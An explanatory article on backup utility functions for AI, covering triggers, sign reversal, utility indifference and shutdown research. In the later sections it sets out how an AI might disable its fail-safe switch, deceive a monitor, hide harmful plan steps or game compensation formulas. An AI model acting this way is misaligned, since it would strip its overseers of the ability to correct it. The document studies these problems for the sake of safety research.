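# Backup utility functions: Caspar Oesterheld's fail-safe proposal for AI goals

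## What a backup utility function is and why it was proposed

A backup utility function is a second goal that an artificial intelligence switches to if its first goal turns out to be flawed. The makers write the first goal, called the primary utility function, hoping for a very good future. The backup is meant to at least prevent a future full of suffering if they got the first goal wrong. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the technique in 2016, when he was a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), an organisation concerned with preventing suffering on very large scales.

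Traffic lights work on a similar principle. Normally, a controller runs a timing program that keeps cars moving. A separate monitor watches the lamps, and if two conflicting directions ever show green at once, it switches the whole junction to flashing red. This slows traffic too much for normal use, but it keeps the fault from sending drivers into each other. The timing program corresponds to the primary utility function, the flashing red to the backup, and the conflicting greens to the trigger, which is the condition under which the backup replaces the primary. The analogy is imperfect because a traffic light controller has no goals that a switch could frustrate, whereas an advanced AI might.

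### Goals as numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function gives 10 to a fast delivery, 8 to a slow one and −50 to an injured pedestrian. If the fast route carries a 5% risk of injury, it scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so the robot takes the safe, slow route, which scores 8. If a programmer types −5 instead of −50, the fast route scores 9.25 and the robot takes it. The rest of the robot works as before and does not detect the mistake.

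That gap between what the makers meant and what they wrote is the problem of goal specification. In a passage quoted in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, says that a human designer presumably specifies the utility function, and that it may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down. People in this debate mostly had a particular kind of machine in mind. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day, which only maximise a reward signal and may learn to hijack it, and considers a future AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". It is natural to imagine swapping one such function for another when the goal is a distinct component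 of the machine, but it is less obvious what the swap would mean where training has shaped the goal.

The failure FRI worried about most was a suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of a population that size lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would exceed that caused by all the atrocities in history.

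### Where the proposal came from

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), formerly FRI, dates Oesterheld's paper, *Backup Utility Functions: A Fail-Safe AI Technique*, to October 2016. His colleague Lukas Gloor had already sketched "backup goal functions" that June, in one paragraph of the report *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016). CLR's web summary of the report, *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (2016), dates the report's last update to July. In August, Gloor and David Althaus gave a talk on backup goals at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco.

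Gloor proposes research on "multi-layered goal functions". The AI pursues the top goal as long as that goal's implementation meets certain safety criteria. Otherwise, it pursues a simpler, less ambitious goal that is less likely to lead to bad outcomes. If U₁ is the primary utility function, U₂ the backup and C the safety criteria, the AI maximises U₁ if C holds and U₂ if C fails. The word "multi-layered" allows for more layers below the second, though Gloor describes only a top layer and a backup. This outline is based on Gloor's text, and Oesterheld's own version may differ, including in its aim and in how it handles further layers.

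It is less clear who first thought of the backup goal than who first published it. Gloor credits Brian Tomasik, another FRI writer, with the report's "central idea", presumably the overall emphasis on fail-safe measures. Gloor also thanks Oesterheld and Max Daniel for contributing to the report's ideas and scenarios, but does not say who suggested the backup goal. It may well have been Oesterheld.

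Gloor first published the report under FRI's name, with the subtitle *Why "fail-safe" measures might be our top intervention*. The current version has the organisation's later name, CLR, and a more restrained subtitle, *In favor of "fail-safe" measures*.

### Gloor's case for planning to fail

FRI's interest in fail-safe measures grew out of an older dispute. Gloor writes that its researchers had for some time been preoccupied with whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. Safety research that gets only part of the way could do harm if a nearly successful attempt to give an AI good goals can turn out worse than a complete failure. By 2016 Gloor thought the general question mattered less than it had seemed, because AI safety covers many kinds of work and a group that cares about suffering can pick out the kinds that make the worst outcomes less likely.

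To pick them out, he sorted bad outcomes into three types.

In the type Gloor calls "controlled AI gone bad", the AI pursues exactly what its makers intended, but their intentions were cruel or careless. In one of his examples, the makers give every living human a planet or a galaxy to rule, with no laws about what happens there, and some of the rulers enjoy hurting others. A backup offers little help in such a case because the goal works as intended, so a safety check written by the same people would probably pass it. Gloor proposes social remedies, such as spreading concern for nonhuman minds and supporting the AI project with the best values, and does not class them as fail-safe measures.

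The second type is the near miss, in which the makers know the risks and try to get things right, but a flaw gets through. Gloor imagines an AI whose goal describes human-like beings and conditions meant to be good for them. Because of a programming error or a loophole, the conditions are actually bad for them, and the AI maximises its goal by filling as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures. An AI whose goal had nothing to do with minds would have no direct reason to create any. Sotala and Gloor cite a more extreme case from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI contains a representation V of everything humans value and maximises it. One small accidental change could leave it maximising −V.

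The third type is uncontrolled AI, whose goals nobody intended. Such goals would probably not concern sentient beings at all, so any suffering would be a by-product. Gloor's main example is "suffering subroutines", worker programs that an AI builds for engineering or research and that can feel pain. He admits that it is unclear whether such programs would work best if they sometimes suffered, but argues that if they did, an AI without compassionate goals would have no reason to avoid using them. He also credits Carl Shulman with a point about how much an AI has left over for other activities. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can use all available matter for that and may spare little for side projects, whereas an AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip has nearly everything to spare and could use it for simulations and strategic calculations that contain suffering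 minds. Because the backup goal is meant to be modest, whoever chooses it has to address this risk.

Complete success would also be difficult, in Gloor's account. To bring about a utopia, the right people have to build the first AI that gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. They have to find a satisfying description of good values and a way to put it into the machine. They may also have to get decision theory (the theory of how an agent should choose) right and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. Gloor argues that avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier, because it means avoiding a subset of futures rather than achieving one very specific outcome.

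In one sense this must be true. Any future mostly free of suffering also avoids the worst, and so do many futures that nobody would want, such as a lifeless universe of paperclips made by machines that feel nothing. But a year of research doesn't necessarily achieve more if it is spent on avoidance. That depends on whether researchers can recognise the bad outcomes in advance, and Gloor's own list of near misses gives some reason to doubt that they can. It includes "black swans", cases in which an AI has proper concern for sentient minds but acts unpredictably because of a flaw in its basic assumptions or in how it makes decisions. Safety checks are hard to write for failures that no one has thought of, so the claim looks solid for crude errors, such as a reversed sign, but weaker for subtle ones.

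Gloor divides fail-safe measures into two groups. The first is targeted safety research, which means solving the problems behind the worst near misses first and working on the AI designs whose failures would be worst. The second is what he calls "graceful fails", which make failure less bad without changing its probability. Stastny (2025) has since taken up this aim for language models in *Plan B*. Backup goal functions are the first of Gloor's two examples of a graceful fail. The second is the dummy goal, a practice goal for early experiments that is easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress by, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly surpasses human intelligence during a test.

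Oesterheld thought graceful fails would be easiest to bring about for near misses, because researchers who are trying to build a safe AI already know they might fail and will listen to someone who offers a fail-safe. People on a careless project would first have to be persuaded to care. But in a near miss, the makers took precautions and believed in their goal, so the trigger has to detect an error that they overlooked.

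### Who has reason to want a backup

This work came from an institute devoted to reducing suffering, but Gloor says the argument also applies to people who give suffering no special priority. He calls fail-safe measures positive, or at worst "unobjectionable", from the standpoint of virtually all other value systems.

Sotala and Gloor defend the idea at greater length. They begin with the common belief that some lives are worse than death, citing a survey in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients said this of conditions such as incontinence or dependence on a feeding tube. They argue that a civilisation can likewise be worse than none at all. They then consider the main moral theories. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, count 10²⁰ miserable lives as exactly as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. They might accept a great deal of suffering if it brought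 even more happiness, but they would always reject a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over all time. Those who believe in rights would object to creating minds that suffer enormously and cannot escape. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would put the victims of such a future first.

Sotala and Gloor both worked at FRI, and they say they did not survey the opposing intuitions. But a similar worry appears in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which they attribute to Yudkowsky. It argues that the design of an artificial general intelligence should be far from any design whose outcome would be worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe being turned into paperclips. This principle requires only that some outcomes are worse than extinction, not that suffering counts for more than happiness.

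Sotala and Gloor report two arguments that such outcomes are too improbable to plan for, even if one accepts that premise. The first is that hardly anyone wants the future to go badly for its own sake. The second, from Shulman, is that even a weak bias towards benevolence could leave a universe with more happiness than suffering. These are fair points about what civilisations will choose to do, but they apply much less to near misses, where well-meaning people cause the disaster by mistake.

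Gloor's appeal to other value systems therefore works for the basic idea of a backup, but less well for a backup whose trigger sometimes fires when the primary goal is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the makers think there is a 60% chance that their primary goal is sound and a 10% chance that it is a near miss, and that the backup would rescue half of the near misses. Give a sound outcome a value of 100, a near miss −100 and the backup's outcome 0. The rescues are then worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 points, so the backup is worth having as long as it replaces a sound goal less than about 8% of the time. Someone who values the near miss at −1,000 would accept false alarms in as many as 83% of the sound cases, and so would build a very different backup. Gloor recognised this difficulty and lists, among the obstacles to the scheme, the need for safety criteria that people with different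 values could all accept.

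## Choosing what the backup should aim at

Quite different goals fit Gloor's description of a simpler, less ambitious backup.

Aviation engineers also have to decide how capable a backup should be. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a design in which a complex component monitors itself and hands over to a backup when it fails. Aviation standards grade components from level A, the most demanding, down to level E. Normally, the complex component can meet level A and its backup only level C, as long as the two are sufficiently independent. If the complex component uses machine learning, engineers could reverse the grades so that the backup meets the stricter standard. In some cases, the backup then only needs to be able to "limp home".

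If an AI's makers can't fully verify its primary utility function, they need a backup that they can verify, which is much easier if the backup is simple. They also need the two goals to be independent. If the primary goal fails because its definition of a sentient being leaves out digital minds, a backup that uses the same definition will leave them out too, however modest its aim.

### Four candidates

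The most obvious backup is to stop acting, but whether that is safe depends on what the machine is doing. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which can simply switch off, with a moving driverless car, which may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. An AI that runs a country's power grid would cause a blackout if it stopped. Stopping is also awkward to write as a goal, because an AI that maximises the probability of being off might first build other machines to make sure that nobody restarts it. A command that halts the program from outside avoids this, but it is an ordinary off switch and not a utility function. In either case, whatever the AI has already built stays in place, so if it has filled a planet with the miserable creatures of Gloor's near-miss example, they go on suffering.

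Sotala and Gloor suggest having an AI buy time so that people can carefully work out what goals to give it. They list this separately from "fallback goals", their name for backup goals, but it could serve as one. For example, the AI might prevent anyone from building another powerful AI for fifty years and otherwise leave people alone. This would keep a very good future possible. However, the AI's makers would have to define "people", "interference" and "a satisfactory solution", and a goal that refers to people can also produce a near miss. For example, an AI that has to keep researchers alive and working until they succeed might never let them stop working.

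A bounded task gives the AI something useful to finish before it stops. The AI in charge of the power grid could keep the grid running for thirty days while engineers bring older control systems back into service, and then shut itself down. Describing such a task is easy, but specifying what the AI mustn't do while carrying it out is harder.

Reducing suffering is closest to FRI's own concerns and is the only one of these goals that would directly make the AI deal with suffering it has already caused. But an AI that cared about nothing else might do best by painlessly killing every creature capable of suffering, which most people would consider a catastrophe. The makers would also have to decide what can suffer, including whether a worker program can, without an accepted theory. Sotala and Gloor describe the requirements for consciousness and suffering as an unresolved problem.

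The ratings below are rough judgements about an AI powerful enough to shape the future.

| Backup goal | How easy to specify | Result if misspecified | Does it invite threats? | Acceptable to people with different values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop acting | Easy for a simple machine, harder for an AI that has built others | The AI may go to extremes to stay off | Hardly | Mostly, though it may give up a very good future |
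| Buy time | Hard, because it refers to people and what they want | People may survive in bad conditions, perhaps indefinitely | Yes, against the people it protects | Mostly, but they may disagree about who uses the time and how |
| Carry out a bounded task | The task is easy, the limits on side effects are hard | Minor if the limits hold, possibly enormous if they don't | Only over the task | Yes, if the task is useful and uncontroversial |
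| Reduce suffering | Hard without a theory of which systems suffer | The AI may kill everyone or, with a reversed sign, maximise suffering | Yes, strongly | Probably not without further constraints |

### Threats from rival AIs

Sotala and Gloor warn against a backup that aims to reduce suffering. In a multipolar scenario, where there are several superintelligent AIs, other AIs could create large amounts of suffering to coerce an AI with this goal.

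A rival might want ten star systems that the AI could use to prevent 10 units of suffering. It could build computers capable of creating 1,000 units and threaten to run them unless it gets the systems. Giving in would leave the 10 units unprevented. Refusing would lead to 1,000 if the rival carried out the threat, so an AI that simply minimises expected suffering would give in whenever it put the chance of that above 1%. The rival could make this threat without caring about suffering itself, but it wouldn't work on a paperclip maximiser, which would be indifferent to what the computers did.

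If rivals knew that an AI would reliably refuse to give in to threats, they would have no reason to threaten it. Counting on this in a backup is risky, though, because the backup takes over when something has gone wrong, and Gloor includes a bad decision theory among the possible faults. Replacing the AI's goal would not fix a flaw in how it responds to threats.

The primary goal may have the same weakness, since rivals can pressure any AI that cares about people by threatening to harm them. Still, a backup that cares only about suffering might concede more readily, because it wouldn't count giving up anything else as a loss. The objection seems strong if several AIs have comparable power, but it is much weaker if one AI controls everything, because nobody is left to make the threat.

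### The paperclip protector

An easily satisfied goal would avoid most such threats, but Gloor worries that an AI with such a goal, such as a "paperclip protector", has more resources to spare for computations that may contain suffering minds. The protector might use a whole galaxy to keep its one paperclip safe, because it maximises the probability of success and some risk always remains.

Suppose an AI controls a thousand planets and can turn each one into paperclips or into computers that plan against threats. A paperclip maximiser gives up a planet's worth of paperclips for every planet of computers, so it stops building computers once another planet of them would add fewer paperclips than that. An AI that only wants to protect one paperclip has no other use for the planets, so it builds the thousandth planet of computers even if that lowers the risk to its paperclip by only one in a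 trillion.

It is uncertain how much worse this makes the protector. A maximiser would also run many computations while it spread through space, and Gloor says only that its room for them "might be small". He adds in a footnote that protectors may be easier to compromise with. A maximiser could offer a protector better protection for its paperclip in return for help making more, which would use up some of the spare planets. This trade would be possible only if a maximiser also existed.

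Gloor thinks the argument also covers AIs that care only about their own reward signal. A clever AI of this kind might put off tampering with the signal until it had taken over. Citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he says it would still want to colonise other galaxies, for protection and to keep its options open. An AI whose goal is to remain switched off could have similar reasons to secure its surroundings first.

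The same tension affects Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill's proposal, in *Risk-Averse AIs*, to train AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. An AI whose utility is the square root of its resources would prefer a guaranteed 25 units (utility 5) to a 30% chance of 100 units (expected utility 3). An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would take the gamble. Diminishing returns therefore make a risky bid for power less attractive. But if an AI with diminishing returns acquired a galaxy anyway, Gloor's argument suggests that it would lose little utility by using most of the galaxy for instrumental computation.

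A backup therefore needs limited means as well as a modest goal. Letting the AI accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success would permit restraint but not require it, because the plan that turns a thousand planets into computers also meets that standard. A cap on time, energy and the number of machines would require restraint, but it would have to cover everything the AI sets in motion. Otherwise, the AI could obey the cap by building another AI without one. This makes the bounded task harder to specify than its short description suggests, though the makers could test many of the limits on weaker systems first.

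### Keeping away from −V

Even a backup with strict limits can contain information that becomes dangerous if a sign is reversed. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues for this reason against giving an early AI a full description of human values, V. A function that ranks every outcome by how much people value it also identifies the worst one. An AI that maximises −V would aim for that outcome, and an extortionist could use V to find the most effective threat.

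Yudkowsky doesn't ask designers to keep an AI equally far from ordinary catastrophes. An AI powerful enough to save the world could probably destroy it if its internal limits failed, so the best its designers can do is prevent that failure, just as a calculator's makers make sure that 17 + 17 doesn't come out as −34. But he thinks outcomes worse than death are much harder to cause by accident. With most simple goals, an AI would kill everyone but do nothing worse, and it would need fairly specific information to do worse. Designers can therefore try to leave that information out, and he thinks the stakes justify doing so even if such an outcome is very unlikely.

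OpenAI described a small, real case of a reversed sign in its 2019 post *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences*. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters preferred. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the text remained fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only once training had finished.

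The reversed system aimed for exactly what had received low scores, which is the danger Yudkowsky describes. The incident is weaker evidence that such an error would survive in a powerful AI, because developers would probably notice such an obvious fault in testing. Errors that arise after deployment are harder to rule out. For example, if an AI keeps learning from a live database, someone might reverse the meaning of one entry and forget to update the program that reads it.

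Yudkowsky considers a patch that gives a reversed AI something harmless to pursue. The makers replace V with U = V + W, where W ranks a meaningless event as the worst possible outcome. In his example, a certain string of characters appears on a piece of paper. If V scores each planet between −100 and 100, and W gives −1,000 to a planet covered in these papers, then reversing the sign of U gives 100 to the worst living conditions and 1,000 to the papers, so the AI makes papers. An extortionist would also threaten to make them, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. W's use against threats resembles a surrogate goal, a decoy that FRI researchers later studied.

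Yudkowsky argues that the patch fails because the AI would delete W. An advanced AI may design its own successor, and it compares possible successors by its current utility function, U. Under U, the papers are terrible, but they are unlikely to appear unless the AI has W, which a fault might reverse or an extortionist might exploit. A successor that maximises V alone is less likely to cause papers to appear, so the AI would prefer to build that one. Yudkowsky says such a function is not "reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent with this function would choose to change it. Without W, a single reversed sign would again make the successor maximise −V.

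A possible repair is to choose an event that nobody otherwise cares about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have less reason to do it. The weights would then be hard to set, because W's penalty for the event has to be large enough to attract a reversed AI but small enough that a working AI doesn't neglect V to prevent the event. Even then, W offers no protection if the fault reverses V alone. In −V + W, the worst living conditions still score 100, while the papers score −1,000.

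Others have suggested multiplying instead of adding. Let U be a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and let X be a switch that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximises X × U sets the switch to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If a fault makes it minimise X × U, it sets the switch to −1 and still makes U as high as possible. This handles a simple reversal, but it doesn't help if U itself gives misery the value meant for happiness.

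Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out. On the Arbital page, he recommends a "Task AGI", an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids all effects except those its operators have approved. It would never explicitly represent the whole of human values. If it learned from labelled examples, death and everything worse than death would get the same "bad" label. Had GPT-2's raters given every poor text the same low score, the reversed training would not have particularly favored explicit text over dull text.

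Under this remedy, a bounded task is a better backup goal than reducing suffering, since an AI that can measure suffering well enough to minimise it could also maximise it. But a safe backup doesn't make the whole machine safe, because if the primary utility function contains V, the machine remains close to −V whatever the backup is. If V is reversed, the backup helps only if the trigger detects the reversal.

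Readers posted two objections on the same page. One doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, it has to compare eating one with not eating one. Another pointed out that an AI that treats death and worse fates alike would have no preference if it had to choose between them. For example, it would not help a severely ill person who begged to die.

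The second objection is especially serious for a backup, which may take over after the AI has done great harm pursuing its primary goal. An AI that reduces suffering would try to end the misery it found, while a Task AGI would leave it alone unless its operators were still around to approve a rescue. A bounded task looks like the better choice if the trigger works early, before the AI has built much, but it could leave the worst of the damage in place if the trigger works late.

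## Deciding when the backup takes over, and keeping the switch intact

How much damage a backup inherits depends on its trigger. As a formula, Gloor's scheme is:

U = U₁ if C holds, and U = U₂ if C fails.

As before, U₁ is the primary utility function, U₂ the backup and C the safety criteria. Gloor doesn't say what the criteria should be. He expects it to be hard to get people with different values to agree on them, and to make sure that the backup takes over in the right circumstances.

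### What to test, and when

The earliest opportunity is before launch, when the makers can test U₁ itself. They might describe a thousand situations, decide how good each is and check that U₁ ranks them in the same order. A handful of sample texts would have exposed the reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment. But a powerful AI looks for the highest-scoring outcome, even if it resembles nothing on the makers' list. In Gloor's example of the miserable creatures, U₁ could rank all thousand situations correctly and still give its highest score to one that nobody thought to describe.

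Testing the AI's plans avoids this problem, because by then the AI has found the outcome it considers best. A monitor could check each plan for warning signs, such as the creation of billions of new minds, before the AI carries it out. But the monitor has to understand the plan. If the AI is much more capable than the monitor, the monitor may struggle to recognise a harmful step, and the AI may have reason to hide it. Results are easier to judge than plans, but by the time they appear, the harm has begun, and the AI may be powerful enough to stop anyone from acting on them.

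The makers also have to choose who or what decides when the backup takes over. People know best what they meant, but they are slow and an AI can mislead them. A separate monitor is fast, but it checks only for what its programmers thought of. The AI knows its own plans in the most detail, but it would judge them with its own concepts. If its concept of a sentient being leaves out digital minds, it would miss their suffering, however many of them there were.

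To write a test C that caught every flaw in the primary utility function U₁, the makers would need a correct account of what they wanted, and they could then use that account as the primary goal. So C is useful only where failure is easier to recognise than success is to specify. This is often the case. For example, a doctor can recognise agony without a theory of the good life. But C will therefore be a list of warning signs, and it will sometimes be wrong.

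Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a monitor checks the AI every month, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 70%. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the chance of switching to the backup by mistake to about 1%, but it would also delay the switch by at least a month when the AI is flawed.

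### What the two errors cost

An invented example shows roughly how good the trigger has to be. Suppose the makers think U₁ has a 50% chance of being sound, a 10% chance of being a near miss and a 40% chance of being a total miss, meaning a goal unrelated to what they wanted. The outcome is worth 100 if the goal is sound, −200 if it is a near miss, −10 if it is a total miss and 0 if the backup takes over. Without a backup, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 0.4 × 10 = 26.

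Suppose we add a trigger that catches 80% of near misses and 50% of total misses. Catching near misses adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16 points and catching total misses adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, so the gain is 18. If f is the share of sound goals that the trigger wrongly replaces, false alarms subtract 0.5 × 100 × f = 50f points. The backup is worth having as long as f is below 36%. The monthly monitor with its 1% error would exceed that limit in less than four years.

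| Assumptions | Gain from catching failures | Cost of false alarms | When the backup pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 50f | f below 36% |
| Near misses are worth −2,000 | 162 | 50f | Even if it always fires |
| The backup is worth −50 | 4 | 75f | f below about 5% |

The limit in the last row is so low because firing the trigger on a total miss does harm, replacing an outcome worth −10 with one worth −50. If the trigger didn't fire on total misses, the limit would rise to 16%. A mediocre backup therefore needs a trigger that can distinguish a near miss from a total miss, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong.

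Engineers can usually make a trigger more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 95% of near misses instead of 80% but raises f from 10% to 40%. If near misses are worth −200, the backup adds 13 points on the less sensitive setting and only 1 on the more sensitive one. If they are worth −2,000, it adds 157 points on the less sensitive setting and 172 on the more sensitive one. Two people who agree on every fact may still want different settings because they disagree about how bad near misses are, so agreeing on a list of warning signs would not be enough to overcome Gloor's first difficulty.

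The backup would be more useful if false alarms did less harm. If it only gives people time to investigate and they can then restore U₁, a false alarm might lose 20 points instead of 100, and the backup in the first row would be worth having even if it always took over. This assumes that the AI lets them restore U₁ even though it is now pursuing U₂.

A rarely used switch is also hard to test. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an engineering essay from Amazon's cloud business, discusses a program that tries a second method of getting memory when the first one fails. Engineers struggle to recreate the exact shortage in which the second method would matter, and that method can fail too. Amazon found that making the main code more reliable usually helped more than investing in a seldom-used fallback. This advice only partly applies to AI, because Amazon can watch its main code fail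 many times and improve it, whereas the makers of a very powerful AI may get one failure. Having so few chances also makes the switch even harder to test, since a trial on a weaker AI may not show how a stronger one would respond.

### Why an AI might disable the switch

An AI that pursues U₁ may interfere with the trigger. Suppose U₁ values the future at 100 if no switch occurs and 0 if one does. The AI puts the chance of a switch at 30%, and disabling the mechanism would prevent the switch but lower the future's value by 5. Leaving the mechanism alone gives an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70, while disabling it gives 100 − 5 = 95. The AI doesn't need a wish to survive or any hostility to people to prefer 95. A near miss would have this incentive as much as a sound AI.

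The incentive disappears if C is a fact that the AI cannot influence, such as whether U₁ passed a test before launch. But then C can't depend on anything the AI does later, so the makers can't use it to catch failures that show only in the AI's plans or results. They also have to make sure that the AI's goal depends on the fact itself rather than on a record of it, such as a file that the AI can edit.

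Writing both goals into a single utility function from the start doesn't solve the problem either. If the AI can reach 100 points when C holds and only 10 when C fails, it will try to make C hold, if necessary by deceiving the monitor. Multiplying U₂ by 20 wouldn't change how U₂ ranks outcomes, but the AI could then reach 200 points when C fails, so it would try to make C fail.

Researchers have studied versions of this problem mainly for off switches. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the problem for two utility functions joined by a switch, which is the form a backup takes. The AI should want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself, but should not want to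 trigger it or prevent it from being triggered.

### Compensating the AI

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore looks for a way to make the AI indifferent to the detonator, so that it has no reason to interfere.

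The method, utility indifference, pays the AI for what it loses. *Indifference utility functions*, a technical note, gives a formula for an AI that changes goals when someone presses a button. In the notation used here, the AI maximises U₁ if no change occurs and U₂ + K if one does, where

K = E(U₁ | button pressed, change fails) − E(U₂ | button pressed, change succeeds).

E is the expected value under the stated conditions. The first term is what the AI could have expected from U₁ if the button had done nothing, and the second is what it expects from U₂. After the change, K is a fixed number, so adding it doesn't affect which action is best under U₂. The makers build in a small chance that the change fails, because otherwise the first term would refer to a situation that never occurs. In the earlier example, the compensation makes the future after a switch also worth 100. Leaving the switch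 alone now gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100, and disabling it still gives 95, so the AI leaves it alone.

Both terms have to be calculated on the assumption that someone pressed the button. Suppose a project has an even chance of being worth 100 or 0, and K instead compensates the AI with the project's average value in cases where nobody presses. The AI could then do what decision theorists call managing the news, by arranging for people to press the button whenever the project fails. The unpressed cases would all be successes, so the compensation would rise to 100, and the AI would expect 100 instead of 50 without having improved the project.

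The amount of compensation also has to be nearly exact. If the AI would lose 5 points by disabling the switch, it leaves the switch alone only if the compensation makes the future after a switch worth at least 83. If it would also lose 5 points by causing a switch, it starts causing switches once that figure exceeds 107. Both limits move towards 100 as the loss from tampering shrinks, and a very capable AI could probably tamper with little loss. The makers therefore can't set the amount in advance, and the formula has to take it from the AI's own current estimates.

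Relying on those estimates also creates a weakness the AI could exploit. According to LessWrong's page on *Utility indifference*, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a flaw in a version that subtracts the most the AI could expect to achieve under U₂. The page warns against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. This is risky for a backup because if an AI could make its prospects under U₂ look worse than they were, it would collect more compensation and then do better than predicted. If U₂ were about reducing suffering, the AI could make those prospects look worse by preparing to cause suffering.

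Even a correct formula only makes the AI indifferent. It acts as though the button will never work, so it won't give up any utility to keep the button working. If maintenance would lower its utility from 100 to 99, it will neglect the button. The AI also has no reason to check that the signal it receives is the one people meant to send, or to give its successors a switch. It might build a successor that maximises U₁ alone, much as Yudkowsky expects an AI to delete W from V + W.

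MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the corrigibility paper, says that no proposal had yet met all the requirements, including passing shutdown behaviour on to new subsystems. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) constructed a safety layer to counteract the incentive to resist a change of goals, and proved results about it in a model of agents that can reason about preserving their utility functions. This is progress on the formal problem, but engineers would still have to show that a given AI fits the model.

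### Shutdown research up to 2026

Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the exact balance that indifference needs. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The last condition excludes an AI that is safe only because it is useless. Soares and colleagues and Thornley both proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent will rarely be neutral about when it shuts down. One of these assumptions is that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that if it is neutral between two options, a small improvement to either one will make it prefer that one.

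In 2024 Thornley proposed dropping that assumption. An AI could prefer more paperclips to fewer when two possible futures last equally long, but have no preference between futures of different lengths. It wouldn't prefer a hundred days of operation to ten, however many paperclips the extra days would bring, so it wouldn't give anything up to delay a shutdown. With some further conditions, it acts as if it were certain that it can't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. To train an AI to behave this way, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length, which teaches it to vary its choice at random. In 2025 Thornley and co-workers reported that the method worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents.

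This approach looks more promising for a backup than a finely balanced utility adjustment, because the lack of preference persists when the values of the futures change. But Thornley grants that it is hard to ensure that such agents always prefer to create successors that allow shutdown. A backup also requires more than a shutdown does, because the AI must be neutral about when the switch occurs and then pursue U₂ competently.

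Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, takes the opposite approach and gives the AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control, it would use its freedom to shut itself down, so the goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. Goldstein argues that the risk of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down, for example by frightening them, is not so serious. If the tripwire were used to trigger a backup, it would respond to the AI's capabilities and not to whether its primary goal is flawed, so it would also replace the sound goal of any AI that became capable enough. In the invented example, that would be acceptable to someone who values a near miss at −2,000 but not to someone who values it at −200.

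An AI might also welcome correction because it is unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its plan is worth 100 to them and a 10% chance that it is worth −500. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 40. If people can recognise the bad case and stop the plan, making the outcome worth 0, the expected value rises to 90, so the AI has a good reason to protect the switch. The argument requires the AI to have some doubt, to value what it would learn from people, and to trust that they would press the button for the right reasons. An AI that sees no chance of the bad case expects 100 with or without the switch, and would disable it if keeping it had even a small downside. A near miss may be such an AI, since its mistake could lie in a possibility it never considers.

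### Faults that both goals share

Even a perfect switch is of little use if the backup has the same fault as the primary goal. Suppose U₁ has a 30% chance of failing and U₂ a 20% chance. If the failures are independent, both goals fail in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. If U₂ fails only when U₁ does, perhaps because both use the same faulty definition of suffering, both fail in 20% of cases. A backup that looked 80% reliable when tested separately would then fail in two-thirds of the cases where U₁ fails.

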